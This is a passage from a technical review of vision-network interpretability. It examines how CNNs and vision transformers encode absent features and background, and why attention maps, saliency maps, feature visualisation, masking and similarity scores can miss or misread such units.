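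For the first output, standard attribution and the most activating patch both showed only left-to-right motion. Non-target attribution showed right-to-left motion with a negative sign, and the least activating patch also contained that motion. For the averaging output, the least activating patch scored exactly zero, which correctly indicates that nothing inhibits this output.

The second network had to learn its task, which was to decide whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image also had 8 to 12 pixels in other colours, and their number carried no information about the answer. The network had two layers and no bias, so a score for "no green pixel" could get its drive only from the other colours. Training produced the predicted construction, with a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green. On images without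 green, this score averaged 0.22, and adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11. (Training didn't always work, and the researchers report the best of five runs.)

Another existing method, which swaps patches between two images until the prediction changes, also found the green pixel. But a swap adds the pixel to one image and removes it from the other, so the result doesn't show whether the network uses the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

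More surprisingly, red and blue pixels inhibited the score for "green pixel", although they don't help distinguish the classes. The second layer's weights for the two scores were roughly equal in size and opposite in sign. A network can therefore encode the absence of a feature even when that absence is irrelevant to its task, which matters for interpreting the results on larger networks.

### Pasting patches into photographs

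ImageNet classifiers have no known answer to compare with, so Hesse and colleagues tested the patches by intervention. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 validation images that activated it most. Into a random corner of each image, they pasted one of the eight 48 × 48 pixel patches that activated the channel least. They also tested random patches, to control for covering part of the image and creating sharp edges, and the most activating patches, as a second comparison.

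| Network | Mean activation without a patch | With least activating patches | With random patches | With most activating patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

In the two CNNs, the least activating patches lowered the mean activation far more than random ones did. Larger patches had larger effects. With 64-pixel patches, VGG19's mean was 2.41 for random patches and −0.38 for the least activating ones. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last stages and weak in the middle ones. In the second stage, for instance, the mean fell only from 0.45 to 0.38.

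These averages are harder to interpret as evidence of inhibition because they were measured before the ReLU, as the negative values show. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 at all 196 positions of a 14 × 14 grid, and a pasted patch affects 25 of them. The channel's average is 2.62 if those 25 values drop to 0, and 0.96 if they drop to −13. These figures are close to VGG19's, but after the ReLU the average is 2.62 in both cases, because the ReLU turns −13 into 0. A patch could therefore cause most of the measured drop without making the channel any less active on the object elsewhere in the image. Measuring after the ReLU, and only at positions the patch doesn't reach, would show how far the inhibition extends.

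The ViT result is much smaller and has a similar problem. The CLS token hardly responded to pasted patches, so Hesse and colleagues took each unit's lowest value over all tokens instead. But a 48-pixel patch covers about nine tokens, and they chose the patch because the unit's value on it is low. The minimum could come from one of those tokens even if the patch had no effect on the rest of the image. This test is therefore weak evidence that ViT-B/16 encodes absences, and it doesn't connect them to the CLS token, which the network uses for classification.

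A separate experiment on ResNet-50 measured predictions instead of activations. For each correctly classified validation image, the researchers found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches.

A patch that shows another breed is also evidence for that breed, so most of that effect probably isn't inhibition. When Hesse and colleagues prevented every neuron from becoming more active than it had been on the original image, the rates fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, and the excess over random patches shrank from 76 percentage points to about 5. The remaining effect of lost activation on predictions is real but small. The researchers consider it a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel. However, those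 patches may have lowered many other channels too, so the result can't be attributed to a single encoded absence.

### Why "not blue" need not mean inhibition

Labels with a NOT in them look like a ready-made list of encoded absences, but they record something else. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that describe where a unit is active. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of positions with the highest activation, then compared this mask $M$ with the outlines of labelled concepts, using the share of their combined area that overlaps:

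$$\mathrm{IoU}(M, L) = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

The search starts with single concepts and keeps adding others with AND, OR or NOT as long as the overlap improves. Formulas with up to ten concepts raised the mean overlap from 0.059 to 0.099. Of 88 inspected units with a meaningful formula, ten had a formula of the form "this but not that", such as "(water or river) and not blue".

A unit's formula can include NOT even if no feature inhibits the unit. Suppose water covers 100 pixels, 60 of them blue, and a unit that detects brown mud is active on the other 40. The unit's overlap with "water" is 40/100, but its overlap with "water and not blue" is 40/40, so the search adds "not blue" even though blue has no influence on the unit.

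The threshold also discards values that could be evidence of inhibition, because it counts a position as inactive whether the unit is just below the cutoff or strongly negative. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticised the restriction to the highest activations and extended the search to several ranges of activation. Their formulas describe more of the unit's behaviour, but NOT still refers to areas that don't overlap.

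In the patch test by Hesse and colleagues, the excluded concepts had no more effect than random patches. The formulas can still accurately describe where a unit is active, and "water and not blue" may be the best short summary of those places. But testing whether the excluded concepts inhibit the unit requires a separate intervention for each NOT.

### When a missing patch counts as evidence

An experiment on skin lesions gives the clearest case of a missing feature affecting a decision. In the ISIC collection of lesion photographs, coloured patches on the skin often appear next to benign lesions, and earlier work had found that networks can use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones. They then fine-tuned a variant of ResNet-50 on 1,168 images.

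The usual remedy, which Hesse and colleagues call presence debiasing, adds a training penalty for any attribution of the benign score to the coloured patch in benign images. This penalty ignores the malignant score, which can still have a negative weight on the patch. If the patch raises the benign score by $w$ and lowers the malignant score by $w$, the difference between the scores changes by $2w$. Removing the first effect still leaves a change of $w$. Hesse and colleagues' own version penalises attribution to the patch for both scores.

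| Training | Bias as in training | No patches | Bias inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The figures are accuracies averaged over five runs. In the last column, the malignant images have the patches and the benign ones don't. The untreated network is almost always wrong there, so it relies nearly completely on the patches. Presence debiasing raises accuracy without patches to 0.77, so it appears to work if inverted patches aren't tested. But part of the shortcut remains, because in the inverted test only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch get the right label. Penalising the second attribution as well raises that share to 43%.

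Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their method largely removes the bias seems too generous. They base it on their network's accuracy of 0.81 on images without patches, which equals that of a network trained on unbiased data. But their network still misclassifies more than half of the malignant lesions that have a patch, and they chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on unbiased data, which favours this comparison. The gain from including absences is solid, though. It also appeared when only half of the training images had the bias (0.46 to 0.64 on the inverted test) and, more weakly, in a ViT-B/16 (0.56 to 0.60).

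For the untreated network, bare skin around a lesion is evidence of malignancy because a coloured patch could have been there. A region that looks empty can therefore be informative about the class, as can a background without visible objects. But the unit in this experiment is a class score for the whole image, so it has no activation map. The experiment does not show that the network marks the bare skin at its location.

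### How much the definition covers

Almost every unit in a trained network has some negative weights, and so has some input that lowers its activation. Since a concept can be any family of patterns with a common effect, the definition may fit nearly all units. Consistent with this, the least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Searching the whole validation set for the patches that a channel responds to least should nearly always find patches with such an effect, whether or not the network uses them.

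Hesse and colleagues point out that a feature can inhibit a unit without negative weights, through normalisation, by exciting all the other units. LayerNorm does this when one large entry in a token shrinks the rest. By the definition, every other positive entry in that token then encodes the absence of whatever produced the large entry.

Hesse and colleagues take the high counts as a sign that image classifiers systematically encode absences. Their better reply is evidence that the inhibition is specific. They selected channels that supply at least 5% of a class's total attribution in ResNet-50 and compared the patches that excite each channel with those that inhibit it. In three examples, the inhibiting patches came from related classes. One channel responds to features of border collies and is inhibited by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. That would help distinguish similar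 breeds, and the researchers argue that it is unlikely to happen by chance with 1,000 classes.

The examples are suggestive, but the paper doesn't report how common the pattern is. For each illustration, the researchers chose three of the eight inhibiting patches by hand so that they showed a single concept. The full sets for two channels contain several unrelated concepts. One could easily test how common the pattern is by measuring how closely the classes of the inhibiting patches resemble the channel's own class, then repeating the measurement after shuffling the channels.

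Another worry is that pasted squares are unnatural. Random patches had little effect, as Hesse and colleagues note, so sharp edges alone can't explain the results. But the least activating patches may also be extreme in colour or contrast, which random patches don't control for. In two experiments, the researchers could compare pasting with an edit that follows the way the data was made:

| Score measured | Original image | Edit that follows the data | Pasted patch |
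|---|---|---|---|
| "No green pixel" | 0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| "Malignant" | −0.06 | −0.73 | −0.98 |

Both kinds of edit lower the scores, though pasting has about a third more effect on the lesions. These are the two cases where the missing feature is a simple coloured mark, which is easy to paste convincingly. A snout is harder to paste, and the researchers suggest that later work use generated images as a more realistic test. They also acknowledge that no edit can remove a feature from a photograph without putting something else in its place.

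Finally, a network may store a concept along a direction instead of in a single unit. Hesse and colleagues reply that the same definition applies to the activation along any direction $v$, and that a unit with several meanings encodes the presence or absence of more features. Applying the definition to directions creates a new problem. If adding a snout raises the activation along $v$, it lowers the activation along $-v$, so every feature detector has an opposite direction that encodes the feature's absence.

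A transformer's patch tokens pass from block to block without going through a ReLU, so a coordinate that goes down when a snout appears may just be a snout detector with its sign reversed. A ReLU avoids this ambiguity by treating positive and negative values differently. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation is unclear for activation functions that treat both signs alike. The same caution applies to their count of 615 units in ViT-B/16.

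The definition is therefore most useful for testing whether the absence of one specific feature activates a candidate background unit. An investigator would name the feature in advance, keep the background that drives the unit in view, and insert the feature elsewhere in the image. If the feature's absence does activate the unit, inserting it should reduce the unit's activation more than inserting other features that excite the network equally strongly.

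### Background that cancels in the class score

With negative weights, a network can also disregard background without having any unit that represents it as uninformative. Suppose sand raises one channel by 2 and another by 1, and a class score weights these channels by 0.5 and −1. The contributions are +1 and −1, so sand doesn't change the score, although both channels respond to it.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, proposed that CNNs do this on a large scale. Shu projected the final channels of four CNNs back into images, using a corrected version of the backward pass that computes gradients. The combined image from channels with positive weights for a class showed both object and background, as did the combined image from channels with negative weights. When the two images were added, the object stood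 out and much of the background cancelled.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), a follow-up paper, points out that such images can be misleading. A unit that computes only the length of the input vector keeps a single number, but its gradient is a scaled copy of the whole input, so projecting it back would show the complete scene. Shu therefore measured the cancellation directly in the class scores.

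One experiment used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Shu altered either the background or the animal, then added up the resulting changes in the predicted class's score separately for channels with positive weights ($U_+$) and negative weights ($U_-$). The ratio

$$R = \frac{(U_+ + U_-)^2}{U_+^2 + U_-^2}$$

is below 1 when the two groups push the score in opposite directions and above 1 when they push it the same way. Over 444 images, it averaged 0.906 for changes to the background and 1.089 for changes to the animal. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is modest. A push of +1 from one group and −0.05 from the other is already enough for a ratio of 0.90, and 178 of the 444 images showed no cancellation for the background at all.

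The background can matter more even when cancellation increases. Under strong blur, the ratio for the background fell to 0.619, yet the score's overall response to background changes grew and accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 25.9%. The groups opposed each other more, but each also responded more strongly.

The channels seem to keep much of the information about the background. Shu blended faint textures into the surroundings of birds and split the channels of another ResNet-18 into four blocks. After subtracting the average effect of each texture, the response in each block matched the response in the remaining channels much better when both came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture (cosine similarity was 0.56 to 0.60 higher). The same held for a middle block of ViT-B/16. This differs from a single null code, but the two could coexist,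 because the test measures what varies between images and would not detect a code that is the same in all of them.

Shu also tested whether particular units in ViT-B/16 have a fixed role in suppressing the background, and found that their role depends on which two classes are compared. Shu weakened the response of one group of 384 feed-forward units to a background texture by 10%. This made the texture matter more for the choice between a coot and a brambling, so the units had been opposing its effect, but less for the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse. A second group showed the reverse pattern. The effects, averaged over 264 images, are only 0.0001 to 0.0004 in the class scores, partly because both the texture and the weakening were slight. But both choices came from the same forward pass, so the difference between them can't come from the units' activations.

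## Why saliency maps and feature visualisations miss or misread these units

People most often inspect a vision network by looking at a heat map laid over the photograph or an image generated to excite one unit. This works well for a unit that detects wings, because it is active on the wing and the wing's pixels cause that activity. For a unit tied to the background, where it is active may not show which pixels drive it or how it affects the output, and most tools show only one of the three.

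### Attention maps

The usual attention map for a ViT is a heat map of the last layer's attention weights from the CLS token to each patch, averaged over the heads. Patch $j$ contributes $\alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight and $v_j$ is its value vector. The map leaves out $v_j$, so it doesn't measure how much each patch contributes, although people often read it as a record of what the network used.

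High-norm tokens show the problem most clearly. They appear as bright specks in an empty sky, but Fesser and colleagues found that equally bright specks can have value vectors close to zero or of ordinary length.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how much attention goes to sinks in ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used V*, a test set of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marked around each object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times as much of the question's attention as it would if that attention were spread evenly across the image. In seven models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the question's attention to the image. The language model mattered more than the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B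 and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder, but sinks received 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second.

Language models also have sinks among their text tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of image sinks point in much the same direction as the key of the text sink. Similarity to the text sink's key separated image sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, whereas the length of the hidden vector did worse than chance in at least one. Searching by vector length can therefore miss sinks in a vision-language model. The shared direction also causes sinks to attract attention. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the image attention, compared with at most 9% when they were given a random key of the same length.

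They then removed this direction from the sinks' keys. In the four sink-bearing models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the attention returned to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the sinks held 29 to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output. The most attended image token never lay on the object in question before the edit, but it did in 16 to 72% of images afterwards, although the object gained no attention.

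The three Gemma-4 models behaved differently. Most of their layers attend only within a sliding window, and the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors have ordinary length, and removing these tokens can change the output considerably, so routinely deleting bright specks from a map isn't safe either.

Registers make the attention map cleaner, but the map still omits part of what goes into the CLS output. In the last attention layer, that output is a sum over the patches plus a sum over the registers, and a map of the image shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. The two smaller models attended mostly to patches and the two larger ones more to registers. They then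 blocked attention to one group or the other. In the smaller models, the patches alone reproduced almost exactly the similarities between images given by the full outputs. In the largest model, the registers did this better than the patches. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the cosine similarity between the patch sum and the total was −0.0092.

That cosine is weak evidence by itself, because a constant vector from the registers would also turn the total away from the patch sum. The comparison across images subtracts the average, which excludes a constant vector but not a fixed vector whose strength varies between images. In the largest model, the share of attention on registers varied widely between images. A fixed vector of varying strength would fit the finding in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the same model classifies equally well with every register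 fixed at its mean. Another explanation is that Lappe and Giese's comparison leaves out the path that carries the CLS token forward from earlier layers. Fixing only the registers' values, while keeping each image's own attention weights, would test the fixed-vector explanation.

Adding registers to an already trained network may not even clean up its attention maps. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose attention maps had the same few bright cells in all three cameras and every frame. Its developers added eight registers to the vision encoder, but early in further training the bright cells were unchanged and the registers had barely changed. The maps did eventually track the objects and the robot's grippers, but by then the developers had also added an extra learned key and value to every attention layer, so the registers may not have caused the improvement.

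A quick check is to average the maps of many unrelated photographs. Cells that stay bright in the average, as in the robot controller, can't depend much on what the image shows. Averaging misses sinks that move from image to image, as they do in CLIP. To find those, an investigator can multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector, and list the products for CLS and the registers next to those for the patches. If a bright background patch still has a large product, replacing its value vector with one from another image shows whether the patch's contribution is specific to the photograph.

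### Top-activating images and feature visualisation

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often collect the photographs that activate it most. Alternatively, they use *activation maximisation*, also called feature visualisation, to generate an image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $R$ penalises unnatural images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) illustrates why the penalty is needed. Without one, the procedure produced a high-frequency pattern that AlexNet classified as a bell pepper and that no person would recognise. Both methods assume that the inputs at the top of a unit's range have something visible in common, and that they explain its behaviour lower down.

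A unit that marks uninformative patches violates the first assumption. Its top-ranked photographs might show a gull against the sky, a cup on a table and a car by a wall. Ranking images by the unit's average activation over the grid makes this worse, because the average doesn't record which patches were active. A register neuron's top images, for example, would mostly be those with the most marked patches.

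Automatic measures of interpretability could filter out such units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The score measures how well an image-similarity model can tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one, given examples of each. It correlates at 0.80 with human results on the same task. But it compares whole photographs and averages each channel over the grid, so a channel that is active on plain backgrounds behind unrelated objects would probably score low. The procedure also skips units with constant activations, which would exclude any unit that supplies a pure bias. A low score means the examples are hard to interpret, and it shouldn't be a reason to drop the unit from a study of background.

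A newer test could have the opposite problem and give an off-object concept a high score. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked 377 people about sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. In one task, participants saw a generated image, the nine top photographs for a feature, and RISE maps of the pixels the feature depends on. They then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph and were scored against that photograph's RISE map. For the off-object concepts in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, RISE highlights the animal. A participant would learn "rabbit", click on the rabbit and score well, even though the feature is active everywhere except on the rabbit. Adding the activation map would reveal the mismatch.

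Colin and colleagues also excluded features active on more than 10% of patch tokens, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per model. If they counted this share over the whole dataset, the rule would remove a code that covers most backgrounds, like ConvNeXt's, but keep features for the rarer high-norm tokens. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, which suggests that people's confidence is not a reliable sign that they have read a feature correctly.

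The second assumption, that a unit's maximum response explains its other responses, has been tested more directly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units in one layer had nearly the same visualisation, without changing the network's accuracy. They added units that are inactive on photographs and become active only at the extreme values that visualisations reach.

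They also tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1, because most networks are not manipulated in this way. They generated images for its output classes and compared the activations in each layer with those produced by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated image for a class was only about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

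Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a neural network unit most and least, and the unit's activation on each, isn't enough to predict its response to other inputs, or even whether that response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The grass detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)$ and the inhibited unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(g-2s)$ from the first section are a small example. They have the same highest and lowest activations, on the same inputs, and differ only when grass and snout appear together.

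Visualisations that are easier to interpret have the same limit. In one study, 58 participants matched images from *VITAL* (2025) to the right word or photographs more easily than images from earlier methods, but the *VITAL* images still show what excites a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

For a suspected background unit, the investigator should also sample photographs from the middle and bottom of its activation range and display the unit's activation map on each one. The least activating images are especially useful when a unit encodes the absence of something. Colin and colleagues show that people can learn about a unit from these images alone, although they treat this as a flaw in the older task that Zimmermann and colleagues automated. When they replaced the most activating images in that task with uninformative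 ones from the middle of the range, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, where guessing would give 50%. Participants could rule out an answer by working out from the least activating images what the unit does *not* respond to.

### Gradient saliency and class activation maps

A gradient saliency map shows $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which a unit or class score $f$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. Many maps display only the absolute value of this gradient, which hides inhibition. The setter unit from the previous section, $z = b + 2r - 3s$, has a gradient of 2 for the red coat and −3 for the spaniel snout. The snout appears most important in an absolute-value map, so a viewer would assume that the unit detects snouts. A map that keeps only positive values omits the snout.

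Strong inhibition can also make the whole map blank. If a red coat and a snout appear together and $b=0$, then $z=-1$ and the activation after the ReLU is 0. A slight change to any pixel leaves it at 0, so the gradient is zero everywhere. An investigator can avoid both problems by computing the gradient of $z$ and colouring positive and negative values differently. Non-target attribution adds the photographs likely to contain an inhibiting feature.

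Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the last feature maps of a CNN. If $F_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the map is

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, F_k(p).$$

The map's average over all positions is the class score, apart from the bias, so the map correctly shows where the score comes from in the last layer. For an off-object concept, however, the pixels that caused the score are elsewhere, though readers usually assume they are at the highlighted positions. If a classifier averages patch tokens, the same formula highlights the lawn around a rabbit, even though the rabbit's pixels drive the activation.

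CAM can also hide background responses. When two channels respond to sand and their weighted contributions cancel, the sand disappears from the map. A channel that adds the same amount at every position changes the class score but not the appearance of the map, because software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1.

Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, show that the location of a channel's activity is a poor guide to whether its weight for a class is positive or negative. They studied three CNNs with large filters and built one map from the channels with positive weights for the correct class and another from those with negative weights. They then drew a box around the strongest region of each map and measured how often it matched the true box around the object.

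| Network | ImageNet, positive weights (%) | ImageNet, negative weights (%) | Birds, positive weights (%) | Birds, negative weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79.0 | 30.9 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the channels that lower the correct class's score locate the object just as well as the channels that raise it. Nobody could tell the two groups' maps apart without knowing which group raises the score and which lowers it. A channel that is active on a bird may therefore be evidence against that bird's species.

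Yasuki and Taki also mapped the first principal component of the final features for bird photographs. In RepLKNet it fitted the bird closely, and in ConvNeXt it covered the bird and some of its surroundings. In SLaK it tended to highlight small regions, some of them unrelated to the bird. Boxes drawn from these maps were correct for 93.6% of images with RepLKNet, 83.3% with ConvNeXt and 30.5% with SLaK.

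The ConvNeXt result does not necessarily contradict Robinson and colleagues' finding that the network's first component matches a code for background. The two studies used different layers, and Yasuki and Taki had retrained their networks on birds. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. If the background scores high on a component and the bird scores low, reversing the sign produces a map of the bird. A bird-shaped map could therefore mean that the network represents the bird or that it marks everything around it. One can distinguish these by checking which region has large activations before subtracting the mean.

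### Masking and baselines

Masking measures the effect of an image region directly. The investigator covers the region, runs the network again and attributes any change in the output to what was covered. This assumes that the cover is neutral, but the network processes a black square like any other input.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton as they blacked out more 16 × 16 pixel patches of an image. With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first.

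A small ViT did much better, mostly keeping its prediction or switching to a related class. Jain and colleagues dropped the removed patches' tokens from its input instead of blacking the patches out. A CNN can't drop patches this way because its filters need a complete grid. The comparison therefore changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it doesn't show that ViTs tolerate black squares. Retraining with half the patches removed made the ResNet more robust too, but made little difference to the ViT.

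The bias also affected LIME, a popular method that scores regions by hiding them in many combinations. When the researchers ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different cover colours, its top regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions. Covering those top regions changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as covering random ones. In the ViT with dropped tokens, removing the regions LIME had chosen for that network changed the predictions fastest.

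Blacking out part of an image can itself activate a background unit, because the black patches are smooth, have no contrast and match their neighbours, like the patches where high-norm tokens and null codes tend to appear. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on each of 60 smooth patches in a grid of 196, and 0 on the rest, including 50 that show a dog. Its average activation is 3.1. If we black out the dog and the unit treats the cover as smooth background, the average rises to 5.6. The unit would then seem to encode the dog's absence, although it is only responding to the cover.

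Dropping tokens avoids the artificial patch but can hide an effect. When a marked patch is dropped, another may take over from it, as Lu and colleagues saw in CLIP, so the output may change little even if the network depends on having a marked patch somewhere.

Integrated Gradients has a related weakness. With a black baseline, it gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, so a black night sky gets no attribution even if the network relies on it. Running the method again with a grey or white baseline would expose this.

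More recent studies deal with the choice of cover in different ways. Bersch and colleagues inpainted the masked regions. Colin and colleagues kept RISE's random masks but rescored their participants' clicks with HSIC, a second attribution method, and the broad ranking of the six models stayed the same. This is stronger evidence for the ranking than for any individual map, because HSIC also perturbs pixels and the two methods could share a bias that makes both highlight the rabbit for an off-object concept.

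It helps to repeat the test with a second filler and, as a control, to cover a piece of background of the same size. Experimenters should record the unit's activation separately inside and outside the covered area. A rise only inside suggests that the unit is responding to the filler, while a change outside means that the covered region had influenced the unit's activation elsewhere in the image.

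### Similarity scores between networks and brains

Other studies compare whole layers, either between two networks or between a network and brain recordings. One common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two sets of activations, with one row per sample and the mean of each column subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}} .$$

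The score is 1 if the samples have the same pattern of similarities in both networks, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Using it assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones that matter. A null code violates this assumption because it can have more variance than all the other features combined. In the following example, networks A and B share a code for background, but their other features are unrelated.

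| Location | Code in both networks | Other feature in A | Other feature in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawn | 20 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cat | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The features in the last two columns are uncorrelated, so without the code the CKA is 0. With the code at a strength of 20 it is 0.9999, and at a strength of 4 it is still 0.94. These scores correctly reflect that both networks separate background from object, but they don't show that the networks have nothing else in common.

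The code can also lower the score. If A and B have the same other feature but only A has the code, the CKA drops from 1 to 0.01. Similarly, in a comparison with brain recordings, a network with a strong null code could look very unlike a brain area that represents the objects in the same way. With one sample per image, the code's strength would depend on how much of each photograph it covers, so it could also produce a match with any brain area that distinguishes plain scenes from cluttered ones.

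Simple cosine similarity can also mislead because it doesn't subtract the mean. Lappe and Giese found an average cosine of 0.9989 between images for the highest-norm register in DINOv2's largest model. A few extreme coordinates dominate that figure, as they do for high-norm patch tokens, so the register could look the same for every image even if its other coordinates differ.

The remedy is to compute and report the score twice, once on the original activations and once with the code's direction removed. Removing the first principal component without inspecting it is riskier, because in RepLKNet that component traced the bird. Repeating the comparison without the most extreme samples, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their very large ResNets, is also worthwhile.

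### Matching tools to candidates

An investigator who relies on the candidates' names can choose the wrong tool. In their abstract, Robinson and colleagues write that null codes "seem to indicate the absence of relevant features", which sounds like an encoded absence. But to find a null code, an investigator has to search for a recurring pattern, whereas to find an encoded absence, they have to test with one particular feature.

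| Candidate | Tools that can reveal it | Tools that can miss or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of background content | Top-activating images with activation maps, followed by a change of texture | Attention maps; CAM, if contributions cancel |
| Null code | Norm, kurtosis and correlation between images; attention maps, if the code attracts attention | Top-activating images; feature visualisation; black masks, which may create the code |
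| Off-object concept | An activation map and a masking map of the same direction, side by side | Either map alone; CAM; attention maps |
| Encoded absence | Minimisation and non-target attribution, followed by inserting the feature | Top-activating images; feature visualisation; saliency maps without signs |
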